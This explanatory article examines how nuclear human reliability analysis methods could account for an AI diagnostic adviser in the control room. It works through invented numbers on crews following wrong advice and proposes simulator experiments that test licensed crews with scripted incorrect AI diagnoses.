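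Dependence between an AI adviser's errors and the crew's is harder to represent. SPAR-H uses five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, to set how much a first error raises the probability of a second. At the "high" level, a human error probability of P becomes (1 + P)/2, so 0.01 becomes about 0.5. Analysts choose the level by considering whether the same crew does both tasks, how close together the tasks are in time and place, and whether new cues appear in between. These criteria suit people working through a series of tasks, but an AI adviser's error and a crew's error may instead be linked by a shared faulty sensor.

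Another difficulty, described in Nuclear AI Wiki, is that the operators' response can depend on both an earlier action and the AI's recommendation. For example, a supervisor might misread the rupture as an ordinary trip and enter that diagnosis into a language model. If the model's output supports the diagnosis, the crew has to decide whether to accept it. The supervisor's mistake affects that decision both directly and through the model's advice. SPAR-H's adjustment accounts for the link between one human error and the next, but not for advice that the first error helped to produce.

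### IDHEAS-ECA: which part of the thinking fails

IDHEAS-ECA, the source of the time and error probabilities used in the Tsinghua simulations, divides a task more finely. In NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, a task can fail through detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, or coordination between teams. For each function that the task needs, the analyst calculates:

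probability of failure = base HEP × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

The base HEP depends on how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on represent conditions such as poor training or distraction. R is a recovery factor, which is 1 unless the analyst can show that the crew would have a specific opportunity to correct the error.

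Diagnosing the rupture depends mainly on understanding. With clear indications and a familiar event, the lowest HEP that the method allows for understanding is 0.001. If the adviser wrongly reports an ordinary trip, the analyst can choose among several entries in the NRC's tables:

- a conflict in key information: 0.05
- conflicting cues that make the diagnosis more complex: 0.1
- misleading key information: 0.3

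All three descriptions fit. A value of 0.05 is reasonable if the crew treats the adviser as one more source that disagrees with the gauges, but 0.3 is better if they treat the advice as the key information. The estimate therefore depends on how much the crew relies on the adviser, which the analyst has to assume because nobody has measured it.

The weights cause similar problems. If the procedure gives no guidance on seeking confirmation when data may be misleading, the weight for understanding is 30. Multiplying 0.05 by 30 gives 1.5, which is above 1, so the analyst would have to treat failure as certain. The large weight is at least consistent with the Halden observation that a crew checked everything because the plant's rules required it. Unclear division of work between people and automation has a weight of 9, but only for carrying out actions. If a crew did not know who should check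 the adviser's diagnosis, the analyst would have to use the general entries for unclear roles and responsibilities, whose weights are only 1.1 for understanding and 1.5 for decision-making.

Many other weights are placeholders of 1.1 or 1.2, which the NRC uses where research suggests that a condition makes people perform worse but does not provide usable error rates. The NRC acknowledges that adding the weights may not always give a good estimate when conditions affect each other, and it has paid for an outside review of the formula's technical basis.

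*Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an interaction from 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants. The odds that staff had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high when the interface was also deficient. The paper proposes a combined factor for mismatches between screens and procedures. The event reports left out many minor incidents. They also did not concern AI advice, but advice that conflicts with the procedure in use could create a similar problem.

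Nuclear AI Wiki describes IDHEAS-ECA as the easiest of the three methods to extend, partly because of a "teamwork" function that could cover people working with an AI. The NRC's report lists no such function. Its nearest equivalent, interteam coordination, covers separate teams, such as the control room and operators elsewhere in the plant. It also assumes that each team has done its own thinking correctly, so it would not cover an AI adviser that has reached the wrong diagnosis. *From Checklists to Chatbots*, which Hildebrandt co-wrote, reports that two of the method's developers also objected to "teamwork" when they reviewed a language model's analysis of a tube rupture. They added that a tube rupture typically needs no coordination between teams.

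The wiki's proposal to count automation bias as a failure of decision-making also needs qualifying, because in IDHEAS-ECA decision-making starts from a correct understanding of the situation. A supervisor who correctly suspects a rupture but follows the adviser's wrong advice anyway has made a decision-making error. If the supervisor instead believes the adviser and so misunderstands the event, the analyst should count the error under understanding.

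The method could still be used. The NRC intends it for both digital and analogue control rooms, accepts that new applications may need additional conditions, and has guidance for adding them. An analyst could add "the adviser gives a wrong diagnosis" to the tables, but would have no measured human error probability for it.

### ATHEANA: the situations that invite an error

ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) starts with the situation. Analysts look for ways in which an accident could depart from what the crew expects, until they find an error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and human factors that makes a wrong action likely. They then estimate how likely each context is and how likely the crew is to make the error in it:

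HEP = sum over all contexts of (probability of the context × probability of the error in that context)

Analysts using this method to look for conditions that could hide a tube rupture from operators might have foreseen the combination of missing alarms and misleading training at Palo Verde.

An AI adviser adds contexts in which the wrong action looks correct because the adviser recommends it. For the tube rupture, analysts could ask which sensor failures would make the adviser report an ordinary trip, and whether those failures would also remove the evidence the crew needs to notice the mistake. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis* rates ATHEANA as the best of the three methods for finding such dangerous scenarios.

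ATHEANA is weaker at estimating probabilities, which come from experts' judgment. Experts who have watched hundreds of simulator runs may judge well how a crew would respond to a failed gauge, but they have no comparable experience of crews with AI advisers. If one expert expected 10 per cent of crews to follow the wrong diagnosis and another expected 60 per cent, the method would give the analyst little basis for choosing between them.

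### Two new branches

Hildebrandt proposes making the adviser visible in the event tree, the diagram of successes and failures that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) follows after an initiating event. One new branch point is whether the adviser's recommendation is right. Another is whether the crew follows it. A simple version needs four quantities:

- a: the chance that the advice is wrong
- r: the chance that the team fails when the advice is right
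- f: the chance that the crew follows wrong advice
- q: the chance that the crew fails without an adviser

For simplicity, the calculation assumes that a crew that follows wrong advice always fails, and that a crew that rejects wrong advice fails as often as it would have without an adviser. The table uses invented values of a = 0.05, r = 0.005, f = 0.3 and q = 0.02.

| Path | Probability that the team fails by this path | Value |
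|---|---|---|
| The advice is right, but the team still fails | (1 − a) × r | 0.00475 |
| The advice is wrong and the crew follows it | a × f | 0.01500 |
| The advice is wrong, the crew rejects it and then fails | a × (1 − f) × q | 0.00070 |

Adding the three paths gives the team's HEP:

P(team fails) = (1 − a)r + a[f + (1 − f)q] ≈ 0.020

In 10,000 hypothetical tube ruptures, crews without an adviser would fail in 200. With the adviser, they would fail in about 48 despite correct advice, in 150 because they followed wrong advice, and in 7 even though they rejected wrong advice. The total is about 205, so the adviser would make almost no difference to the number of failures.

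The result depends heavily on f. If crews follow wrong advice only 10 per cent of the time, the team's HEP falls to about 0.011. If they follow it 60 per cent of the time, it rises to about 0.035. In the tube-rupture sequence from the beginning, with a frequency of 0.002 per year and a 0.05 chance that the remaining safeguards fail, the last figure gives:

0.002 per year × 0.035 × 0.05 = 0.0000035 per year

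Without an adviser, the frequency of this accident would be 0.000002. The adviser would increase it by about three-quarters, even though the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time.

The adviser breaks even when the failures it prevents equal the failures it adds:

(1 − a)(q − r) = a × f × (1 − q)

With the invented values, this gives f ≈ 0.29, so the adviser reduces the team's HEP only if crews follow fewer than about 29 per cent of its wrong diagnoses. At 94 per cent accuracy, the figure Bye contrasts with nuclear requirements, the limit would be about 24 per cent.

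The same formula can use the IDHEAS-ECA entries as estimates of the whole term in square brackets. The team HEP is about 0.020 without an adviser. With one, it falls to about 0.007 if the analyst treats wrong advice as a conflict in key information (0.05), but stays at about 0.020 if the analyst treats it as misleading key information (0.3). The choice between these two plausible descriptions could therefore decide whether the adviser appears worth installing.

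### What the simple tree leaves out

A crew that follows wrong advice may notice the mistake while there is still time to recover. If half of these crews recovered, the team's HEP at f = 0.6 would fall from 0.035 to about 0.020. Such a high recovery rate would need justification. To credit recovery, the NRC requires a feasible way to correct the error, a cue that reveals it, someone responsible for noticing the cue, and enough time. The crew may still explain the cue away if the adviser keeps repeating its diagnosis.

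The assumption that crews that reject wrong advice fail as often as crews without an AI adviser could be wrong. They may fail more often because they lost time disputing the advice, or less often because the disagreement led them to recheck the gauges.

The value of r hides another decision, because crews can reject right advice. Suppose they reject it 20 per cent of the time and then fail at the unaided rate of 0.02, but fail at a rate of only 0.00125 when they accept it:

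0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.00125 = 0.005

In this example, when the advice is right, four-fifths of the failures come from crews that rejected it. Training that made crews more suspicious might lower f but raise r. An experiment that used only wrong advice would miss any rise in r.

*Human Reliability Analysis* proposes three new failure events for the PRA: following incorrect AI advice, overriding correct advice and failing to detect a hallucination (invented information that the AI presents as fact). The first corresponds to f and the second is part of r. The third overlaps with the first, since an operator may follow a wrong diagnosis because of an invented fact, so an analyst who added both probabilities would count some failures twice. Counting the hallucination separately makes sense only if it causes a different error, such as operating the wrong valve after a correct diagnosis.

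The adviser's own error rate, a, is also uncertain. With f = 0.3, raising a from 0.01 to 0.10 increases the team's HEP from about 0.008 to 0.036. Similarly, AI reliability and automation bias were the main sources of uncertainty in Hildebrandt's illustrative calculations.

### When the adviser and the crew fail together

The formula uses the same q whether the adviser is right or wrong. But the cases an adviser gets wrong may also be hard for people, as the missing alarms at Palo Verde were.

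To see the effect, divide the ruptures into two groups, again with invented numbers. In the 90 per cent that are easy, crews without an adviser fail 1 per cent of the time. In the 10 per cent that are hard, they fail 11 per cent of the time. The average is still 0.02. The adviser is never wrong in easy cases but is wrong in half of the hard ones, so a is still 0.05. If r also stays at 0.005 and f at 0.3, the team's HEP rises from about 0.020 to 0.024:

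0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.11) ≈ 0.024

The break-even value of f falls from 0.29 to about 0.22. The adviser now helps less because most of its right answers come in cases that crews would have handled well without it.

Crews may also follow wrong advice more often in hard cases, since there is less evidence against it. Suppose an experiment with clear indications found f = 0.2, but the true value in hard cases was 0.5. The simple formula would predict a team HEP of about 0.016, but the actual figure would be about 0.032, which is higher than with no adviser.

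Agreement with the user creates a different kind of dependence. Say the crew's first impression is wrong in 10 per cent of ruptures. A language model gives wrong advice in 23 per cent of those cases, but in only 3 per cent of the others. Its overall error rate is still 5 per cent:

0.1 × 0.23 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.05

Suppose crews follow wrong advice 90 per cent of the time when it confirms their mistaken first impression, but only 10 per cent of the time when it contradicts a correct one. They would then follow about 47 per cent of all wrong advice. An experiment in which every crew started with a correct impression would find a rate of 10 per cent, and an analyst who used that result would estimate a team HEP of 0.011 instead of about 0.029.

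In July 2026, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh presented a method for representing such links, according to the Risk Institute at UCLA. It uses a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, and separates three sources of dependence: an earlier action that affects a later one, conditions that two actions share, and conditions that change during the event. With an AI adviser, examples could be the crew accepting its diagnosis, a failed sensor that gives both the crew and the AI wrong readings, and a growing number of alarms that leaves less time to check the diagnosis.

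Cheng and colleagues applied the method to a valve operation, using evidence from earlier actions to update the HEPs of later ones. They found that dependence between actions does not always increase risk. The same could be true when a crew uses an AI adviser. A crew that catches the adviser making an obvious mistake early in an accident may check the adviser's next diagnosis more carefully. The network could represent this effect, but the analyst would still need data on how much more carefully crews check.

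### A better adviser and a less careful crew

Improving the adviser lowers a, but a long run of right answers may lead crews to check less, which raises f. The next table uses the simple formula again and keeps r at 0.005 and q at 0.02. All values are invented.

| Chance of wrong advice (a) | Chance that the crew follows it (f) | Team's HEP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
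| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.011 |

If crews stay as careful as before, reducing the adviser's error rate from 5 to 2 per cent lowers the team's HEP by about a third. If they start following 40 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, the team's HEP is higher than it was with the 5 per cent error rate. Reducing the error rate to 1 per cent brings no improvement if crews follow 60 per cent of the wrong diagnoses (f = 0.6).

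All of these combinations are better than having no adviser. An adviser with an error rate below about 1.5 per cent would reduce the team's HEP even if crews followed every wrong diagnosis. That favours a very accurate adviser, but only if it stays accurate in accidents. An adviser that is wrong in 1 per cent of ordinary disturbances but 10 per cent of tube ruptures could make crews less careful during ordinary disturbances and then mislead them during a rupture.

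### Whether the tree needs the branches

An analyst who shares Bye's view could keep the event tree unchanged. The tree would still branch on whether the crew diagnoses the rupture, and the AI adviser would be one of the conditions that affect the probability of a correct diagnosis. On this view, wrong advice counts as misleading information, which HRA methods already include.

The arithmetic supports this for a single diagnosis. The separate paths add up to an HEP of 0.020, and the rest of the PRA gives the same result whether the analyst enters that figure or draws the branches. The formula also isn't specific to AI. At Palo Verde, *a* could have been the chance that the written logic tree was wrong, and *f* the chance that the crew followed it.

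The NRC also allows analysts to split a failure event by situation. Its example uses one event for an experienced crew and another for a less experienced one. An analyst could also use separate events for right and wrong AI advice without changing the method, so part of the dispute is about what to call an existing practice.

A sequence with two tasks is a harder test. Suppose the crew has a second chance to identify the rupture at a later step, and the accident continues only if it fails both times. The adviser gives the same diagnosis at both steps, and the values from the first example apply to each. An analyst who used the combined HEP and treated the two steps as independent would calculate:

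0.020 × 0.020 = 0.0004

But if the adviser is wrong at the first step, it is also wrong at the second. With wrong advice and f = 0.3, the crew fails each step with a probability of 0.314. Keeping the two situations apart gives:

0.95 × 0.005² + 0.05 × 0.314² ≈ 0.005

The chance of failing at both steps is about 12 times the first estimate, even though the crew's responses are otherwise independent. A crew that had accepted the diagnosis once would probably be more likely to accept it again.

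Defenders of the existing methods can answer that no competent analyst would treat the two steps as independent, because the same crew performs both in the same room within a short time and SPAR-H's rules would therefore call for strong dependence. Assuming strong dependence helps avoid underestimating the risk, but it is less useful for deciding whether to install the adviser, because the analyst would make the same assumption without it. At complete dependence, the chance of failing both steps is 0.02 either way, so the calculation could not show that the adviser had removed the benefit of a second look.

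The branch for whether the advice is right is therefore worth drawing when one adviser affects several tasks in the same accident, or when the fault that makes its advice wrong also disables other equipment modeled in the PRA. The branch for whether the crew follows the advice is easier to leave out, because following wrong advice is a human error in a particular situation, and HRA methods already exist to estimate such errors. The analyst can include f in the HEP for that situation if someone has measured it.

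## The studies that would supply the missing data

Researchers have not yet tested how reactor crews respond to deliberately wrong advice from an AI, but medical researchers have run several such trials with doctors and nurses. A reactor experiment could borrow much from those trials.

### Wrong-advice trials in medicine

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. Some received error-free suggestions, and others received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 physicians, in which researchers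 planted errors in three of six cases to test a prompt meant to encourage checking.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Each radiologist worked alone, so a reactor crew might do better.

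The largest of these experiments had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each judged ten patients with no AI, an AI prediction, AI notes on the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. The researchers measured performance by how much more concern participants showed for patients heading for an emergency than for the others. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent, and the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100 per cent. The notes made little difference, even when they did not support the prediction. The researchers recommend testing people and AI together with advice that ranges from good to poor.

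### The central experiment

Each licensed crew would face three accidents on a full-scope simulator: one with no AI adviser, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. The first would show how well the crew diagnoses faults unaided, and the other two would show whether it accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise recommends that workplace tests measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

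The three accidents should be about equally hard, and each should have a plausible wrong diagnosis. For example:

- A steam generator tube ruptures, and the wrong advice is that this is an ordinary trip.
- Normal feedwater fails while some level gauges stick, and the wrong advice is that the steam generators have enough water.
- A small coolant leak starts, and the wrong advice is that a pressure instrument has failed.

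In all three, the wrong advice is falsely reassuring, an error crews are more likely to miss than a false alarm. A later version could test false alarms. To show how much the amount of contrary evidence matters, half the crews should have several indications outside the adviser's panel that contradict the wrong advice, and the other half should have only one.

Researchers should take the wrong advice from a real adviser's mistakes rather than simply invent it. They could run the adviser on thousands of simulated accidents, without a crew, and choose from the ones it gets wrong. This would also give an estimate of its error rate. They would then show every crew the chosen advice in the same words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used a similar method with medical questions. They generated a language model's answers in advance and showed each of 192 participants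 four correct and four incorrect ones.

The wrong-advice run should come last, since a crew that notices the adviser's mistake will be more suspicious afterwards. The other two runs would come first, in random order. Researchers can pair the three accidents with the three kinds of advice in six ways, and the two possible run orders bring the total to 12 combinations. With 24 crews, each accident would be paired with wrong advice for eight crews.

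Always putting the same condition last could skew the results, because crews may be tired or warmed up by then. A few extra crews should therefore get correct advice or no advice in their last run. If they perform about as well as crews that had the same condition earlier, the order probably matters little.

### What the crews know beforehand

*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) reports an experiment on visual displays. The researchers told participants that the AI's suggestions could be wrong, but gave them no accuracy figure and no feedback after each decision. This kept differences in trust from obscuring the effect of the displays.

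In an experiment meant to supply a human error probability (HEP), the crews should know whatever the plant would tell them about the adviser before putting it into service, including its tested accuracy and known weaknesses. They should also practise with it first, mostly on faults that it diagnoses correctly. Researchers can tell them that equipment and software may fail during the session without saying when.

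The consent form should say that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. Afterwards, they should show each crew the wrong advice and the evidence against it, so that nobody goes back to work with a false belief about the plant. The results should not count towards anyone's licence.

### What to record

| Measure | How to record it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The cause the crew names and the procedure it opens | How often crews follow right and wrong advice |
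| Time | Minutes from the first alarm to the diagnosis and to the main action | Whether right advice saves time and disputing wrong advice costs time |
| Checking | Displays opened, readings spoken aloud, eye movements | Whether the crew looked at the contrary evidence |
| Override | Advice the crew rejects, with its reason | Whether the crew rejected it for a good reason |
| Discussion | Who first doubts the advice and how the supervisor responds | Whether colleagues catch errors that one person would miss |
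| Recovery | When a crew that followed wrong advice corrects itself | How much credit for recovery an analyst can justify |
| Plant outcome | Water levels, coolant lost, safety limits crossed | Whether the error would matter in a risk assessment |

Studies should record how much people check a model's answers as well as how often they agree with it, because measuring agreement alone can miss changes in checking. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, when the model displayed its uncertainty about each step of its reasoning, people did not agree with it more often, but they did fewer internet searches and opened fewer of the links provided.

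Researchers also need to know what the crew thought before the advice appeared. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people whose first answer differs from the AI's switch to a correct AI answer, and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI's is wrong. Asking a crew to write down its first diagnosis could change its behaviour, so in the main experiment researchers should infer the diagnosis from what the operators say to each other before the advice arrives.

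The researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as following wrong advice. Opening the wrong procedure and closing it a minute later differs from working through it for half an hour. With so few crews, a definition chosen afterwards could change the result. Medical researchers publicly registered the plan for *Trust or Verify?*, a trial of doctors using ChatGPT-4o, and reactor researchers should do the same.

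### Good judgment or general caution

If crews follow wrong advice less often after a training course, they may have learned to recognise it or simply become reluctant to follow any advice. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* proposes using it to compare users' trust in a language model with the model's trustworthiness. The Idaho researchers want to detect both misuse of unreliable models and disuse of reliable ones.

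Psychologists use the theory for decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a test result indicates disease. As OECS, an online encyclopedia, explains, plain accuracy mixes how well people can tell two situations apart with how cautiously they respond. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to AI advice. The hit rate H is how often people follow right advice, and the false alarm rate F is how often they follow wrong advice. Two formulas use these rates:

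d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative c means they are generally ready to accept advice, and a positive c means they are generally reluctant to.

Here is an example with invented rates:

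| Crews | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| A general warning that the AI makes mistakes | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| Training in which gauges to compare with the advice | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |

Crews given the warning followed wrong advice two-thirds less often, but their judgment did not improve. If an experiment gave equal amounts of right and wrong advice, these crews and crews with ordinary training would both respond correctly 80 per cent of the time. Only crews taught which gauges to compare became better at telling right advice from wrong.

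The warning could still be worth giving. Under the earlier risk calculation's assumptions (wrong advice in 5 per cent of accidents, and failure rates of 0.00125 after accepting right advice and 0.02 unaided), the combined HEP for crew and adviser would be about 0.019 with ordinary training, 0.012 with the warning and 0.009 with the gauge training. Caution helps in this example because crews can usually find the fault without the adviser. A risk analyst therefore still needs H and F themselves, while d′ and c mainly help designers and trainers choose a remedy.

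Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people could barely tell good advice from bad and mostly kept their own answer. Reactor crews have more ways to check advice, so their d′ may be much higher.

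Crews without an adviser have no advice to follow, so this version of the theory cannot include them. Researchers can instead treat the rupture itself as the signal and count how often crews report one when it has happened and when it has not. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used a similar approach with 290 people who judged whether a theme was present in a text. Participants had either no AI help or one of four kinds, and the researchers used the same two measures for every group.

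In a small sample, d′ has no finite value if no crew follows wrong advice, because z(0) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. But the corrected d′ is 3.2 if eight crews all respond perfectly to right and wrong advice, and 4.1 if 24 crews do. The difference comes entirely from the number of crews, so researchers should always publish the raw counts too.

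### How many crews

As with validation tests, a few crews without a failure cannot show that the failure rate is low. If none of eight crews follows wrong advice, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is about 31 per cent, because (1 − 0.31)^8 ≈ 0.05. For n independent crews without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It takes 29 crews without a failure to show that the rate is below 10 per cent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent.

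Comparing two groups takes more crews. Suppose 30 per cent of crews follow wrong advice with one display and 10 per cent with another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of crews in each group is:

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9)]² / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62

The 0.2 is the average of the two rates. The study would need 124 crews in all. Seven crews visited Halden in 2023, and at that rate it would take nearly 18 years to get that many.

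A first experiment with 24 crews could still be useful. If none followed the wrong advice, the upper bound on the rate of following it would be about 12 per cent, well below the break-even rate of about 29 per cent in the earlier example. If 18 did, the rate would almost certainly be above break-even. If 7 did, the plausible range would run from about 15 to 49 per cent, and the researchers would need more crews to tell whether the adviser helped or harmed.

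Repeated runs by the same crew are not independent, so eight crews tested four times each provide less evidence than 32 crews tested once. Suppose one crew in five always follows wrong advice and the rest never do. The chance that eight crews include none that follow it is 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent, however many times each crew repeats the test. An analyst who treated the runs as 32 independent trials would calculate the chance of seeing no failures as 0.8^32, or less than 0.1 per cent, and would be far too confident in a result with no failures.

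Real crews will vary less sharply, and statisticians use a correlation ρ between runs by the same crew to allow for this. With m runs per crew, the approximate number of independent trials is:

total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With four runs per crew and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between runs by the same crew, the 32 runs provide about as much information as 17 independent runs. This estimate does not account for what crews learn from catching the adviser's first mistake, so later runs would need a separate analysis.

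If crews given correct advice fail with a probability of around 0.005, no realistic experiment could measure that rate directly. Researchers could instead measure how often crews reject correct advice, then use existing human reliability data to estimate what happens after a rejection.

### Is AI different from older automation?

The direct comparison proposed earlier, with 39 crews in each group, could show that a language model misleads crews much more often than a conventional display. Supporting Bye's view that the two are similar would require more crews. If 20 per cent of crews in each group followed wrong advice, a study would need about 198 crews per group to show with 80 per cent power that the language model's rate was no more than 10 percentage points higher.

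Nobody will recruit 396 licensed crews for one experiment. Measures such as time to diagnosis need fewer crews, since about 25 per group could reveal a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. If crews took equally long to reach a diagnosis and checked the same gauges with both systems, that would be moderate evidence for Bye's position, even without a precise error rate.

These studies have to measure behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a conversational language model with a conventional dashboard for industrial decisions, but it asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system later.

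Researchers should also vary the explanation separately from the diagnosis. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to factual questions with either sound or flawed reasoning. People accepted 94 per cent of the answers with sound reasoning and 86 per cent of those with flawed reasoning. In the published example, the answer is correct even when the reasoning is flawed, so 86 per cent is not a rate for following wrong answers. People accepted 96 per cent of answers when a sentence expressed confidence and 84 per cent when it expressed doubt. In a control room, researchers could combine right and wrong diagnoses with confident and doubtful wording to see whether doubt makes crews check more only when the diagnosis is wrong.

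### Advice before or after the crew's own diagnosis

A separate study should test Hildebrandt's conflicting recommendations on when to consult an AI. Some crews would see the advice at once, and others only after recording their own diagnosis. Recording a diagnosis first might protect crews from wrong advice, but it would take time and might make them defend a mistaken first impression.

Berger and colleagues' work suggests an arrangement for a third group. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. When the researchers simulated this from existing judgments, it was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. After a disagreement, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only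 47 per cent of the time, whereas people who saw wrong advice that conflicted with their own answer kept their answer 80 per cent of the time.

For a reactor, most of the risk may come from the cases in which the AI is wrong, so an arrangement that is better on average could still be more dangerous. The arrangement also needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, and a crew in an emergency may not have one to spare.

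The timing of advice matters more in an unfolding event than in a written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested spoken AI suggestions given while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. A control-room study could give crews advice either two or ten minutes after the first alarm, to see whether early advice stops them from looking for other causes.

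Korean researchers may have another arrangement to test. IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025) lists a talk by Jung Sung Kang and Seo Ryong Koo on using "deliberate cognitive friction" to reduce operators' over-reliance on AI. Friction here means making people think before they can accept advice. For example, an AI adviser might require the operator to enter a steam generator level before it shows its diagnosis.

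### Months of use

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied how people's experience with an aid affects their performance. But a laboratory cannot reproduce a year of shifts in which the aid is almost always right, so it cannot show how such a year affects a crew.

Plants could put an AI adviser on their training simulators and randomly assign crews to receive wrong advice in a test after one, six or twelve months. Each crew would take only one test, because repeated tests would teach it to expect errors. If the rate of following wrong advice rose from 10 per cent after one month to 30 per cent after twelve, researchers would need 62 crews at each of those two points to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Ten plants with six crews each would supply about half of those 124 crews.

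Checking is easier to track over time, because researchers can count the gauges a crew consults in every session, even when the advice is right. A steady fall in that count would be an early warning. Testing crews with wrong advice would help show whether they had become complacent or had only dropped unnecessary checks.

A study of skill loss needs a comparison group that trains without the AI adviser. Both groups would diagnose faults unaided at the start and again after a year. If the crews that used the adviser became slower or less accurate relative to the comparison group, analysts would have to raise those crews' error probability for accidents in which the adviser fails or the crew rejects its advice.

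### New versions and the GAINE framework

Suppose the old version of an AI adviser misdiagnoses 50 of 1,000 simulated accidents and the new version misdiagnoses 40, including 30 that the old one got right. The new version is better on average, but crews used to the old one would not expect those 30 errors.

Developers can find such changes without a crew by running both versions on the same stored accidents. They then have to decide whether to test with people again. The GAINE framework from INL, which Boring and colleagues adapted from an earlier framework for evaluating control rooms, helps them decide. It divides a language model's life into four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it. For each phase, developers ask whether the system is built correctly, whether it does what users need, and how it compares with other systems or earlier versions.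 They can answer each question with automatic tests or human evaluation, which makes 24 kinds of evaluation.

Boring and colleagues consider human evaluation essential when there is no objective measure of a correct answer, when a model could produce a plausible output without the relevant knowledge, when people will use the output for safety-critical work, or when developers reuse a model for a new purpose. An AI adviser in a control room could meet all four conditions.

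In much of GAINE's human evaluation, experts review a model's output. An expert at a desk knows the output is under review and has time to find flaws, so these reviews help estimate how often an adviser is wrong, but not how often a busy crew would follow its wrong advice. GAINE also provides for user tests, comparative studies with people and regular audits of how people work with the system. Wrong-advice trials belong among these, but the framework does not specify them. Boring and colleagues leave the choice of particular measures to future guidance.

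A reasonable rule would be to repeat the crew tests after an update if the adviser makes new errors in accidents that matter for safety, or if its wording, confidence scores or display change noticeably. The tests should include crews used to the old version and crews that have never used it. If only the first group misses the new errors, the plant should retrain those crews before installing the update.

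Testing after every update would be too slow for models that change every few months, unless the plant freezes a tested version. Researchers can reuse the same accident scenarios and scripted advice so that results from different years remain comparable.

### Finding crews and sharing results

Ordinary training is the most practical source of crews, and it also reduces suspicion. Visitors to a research laboratory expect researchers to trick them, whereas crews in training expect plant faults but not necessarily a misleading adviser. People who notice many errors in the advice may also become unusually careful, and the experiment would then underestimate how often they would follow wrong advice at work. The share of wrong advice was half in Villavicencio and colleagues' study and 30 per cent in the later part of the mammogram study, far more than a plant would tolerate. If a crew got right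 advice in six practice exercises and one measured run, and wrong advice in one other run, the share would be only one in eight.

Researchers should ask crews afterwards whether they suspected anything, and report the results with and without the crews that did. Colleagues talk, so a plant should test all its crews within a few weeks or vary the wrong advice between crews.

Actors can also play some of the roles. Watkins and colleagues report that a scripted supervisor kept runs comparable at the NRC's test facility. In a trial where the AI adviser gives a wrong diagnosis, a scripted supervisor could accept it in every run, and researchers would record whether any operator challenged the supervisor. This would not give an error rate for a whole crew.

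Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than time. Operators may worry that their employer will see their mistakes, and plants may worry that regulators or competitors will. A plant could keep the recordings and share only a coded summary without names. IFE already has software that could help. STEAMS synchronises audio, video, screen content, operator actions and plant data from a simulator session in one recording, and SCORE gives evaluators a structured form for rating crews.

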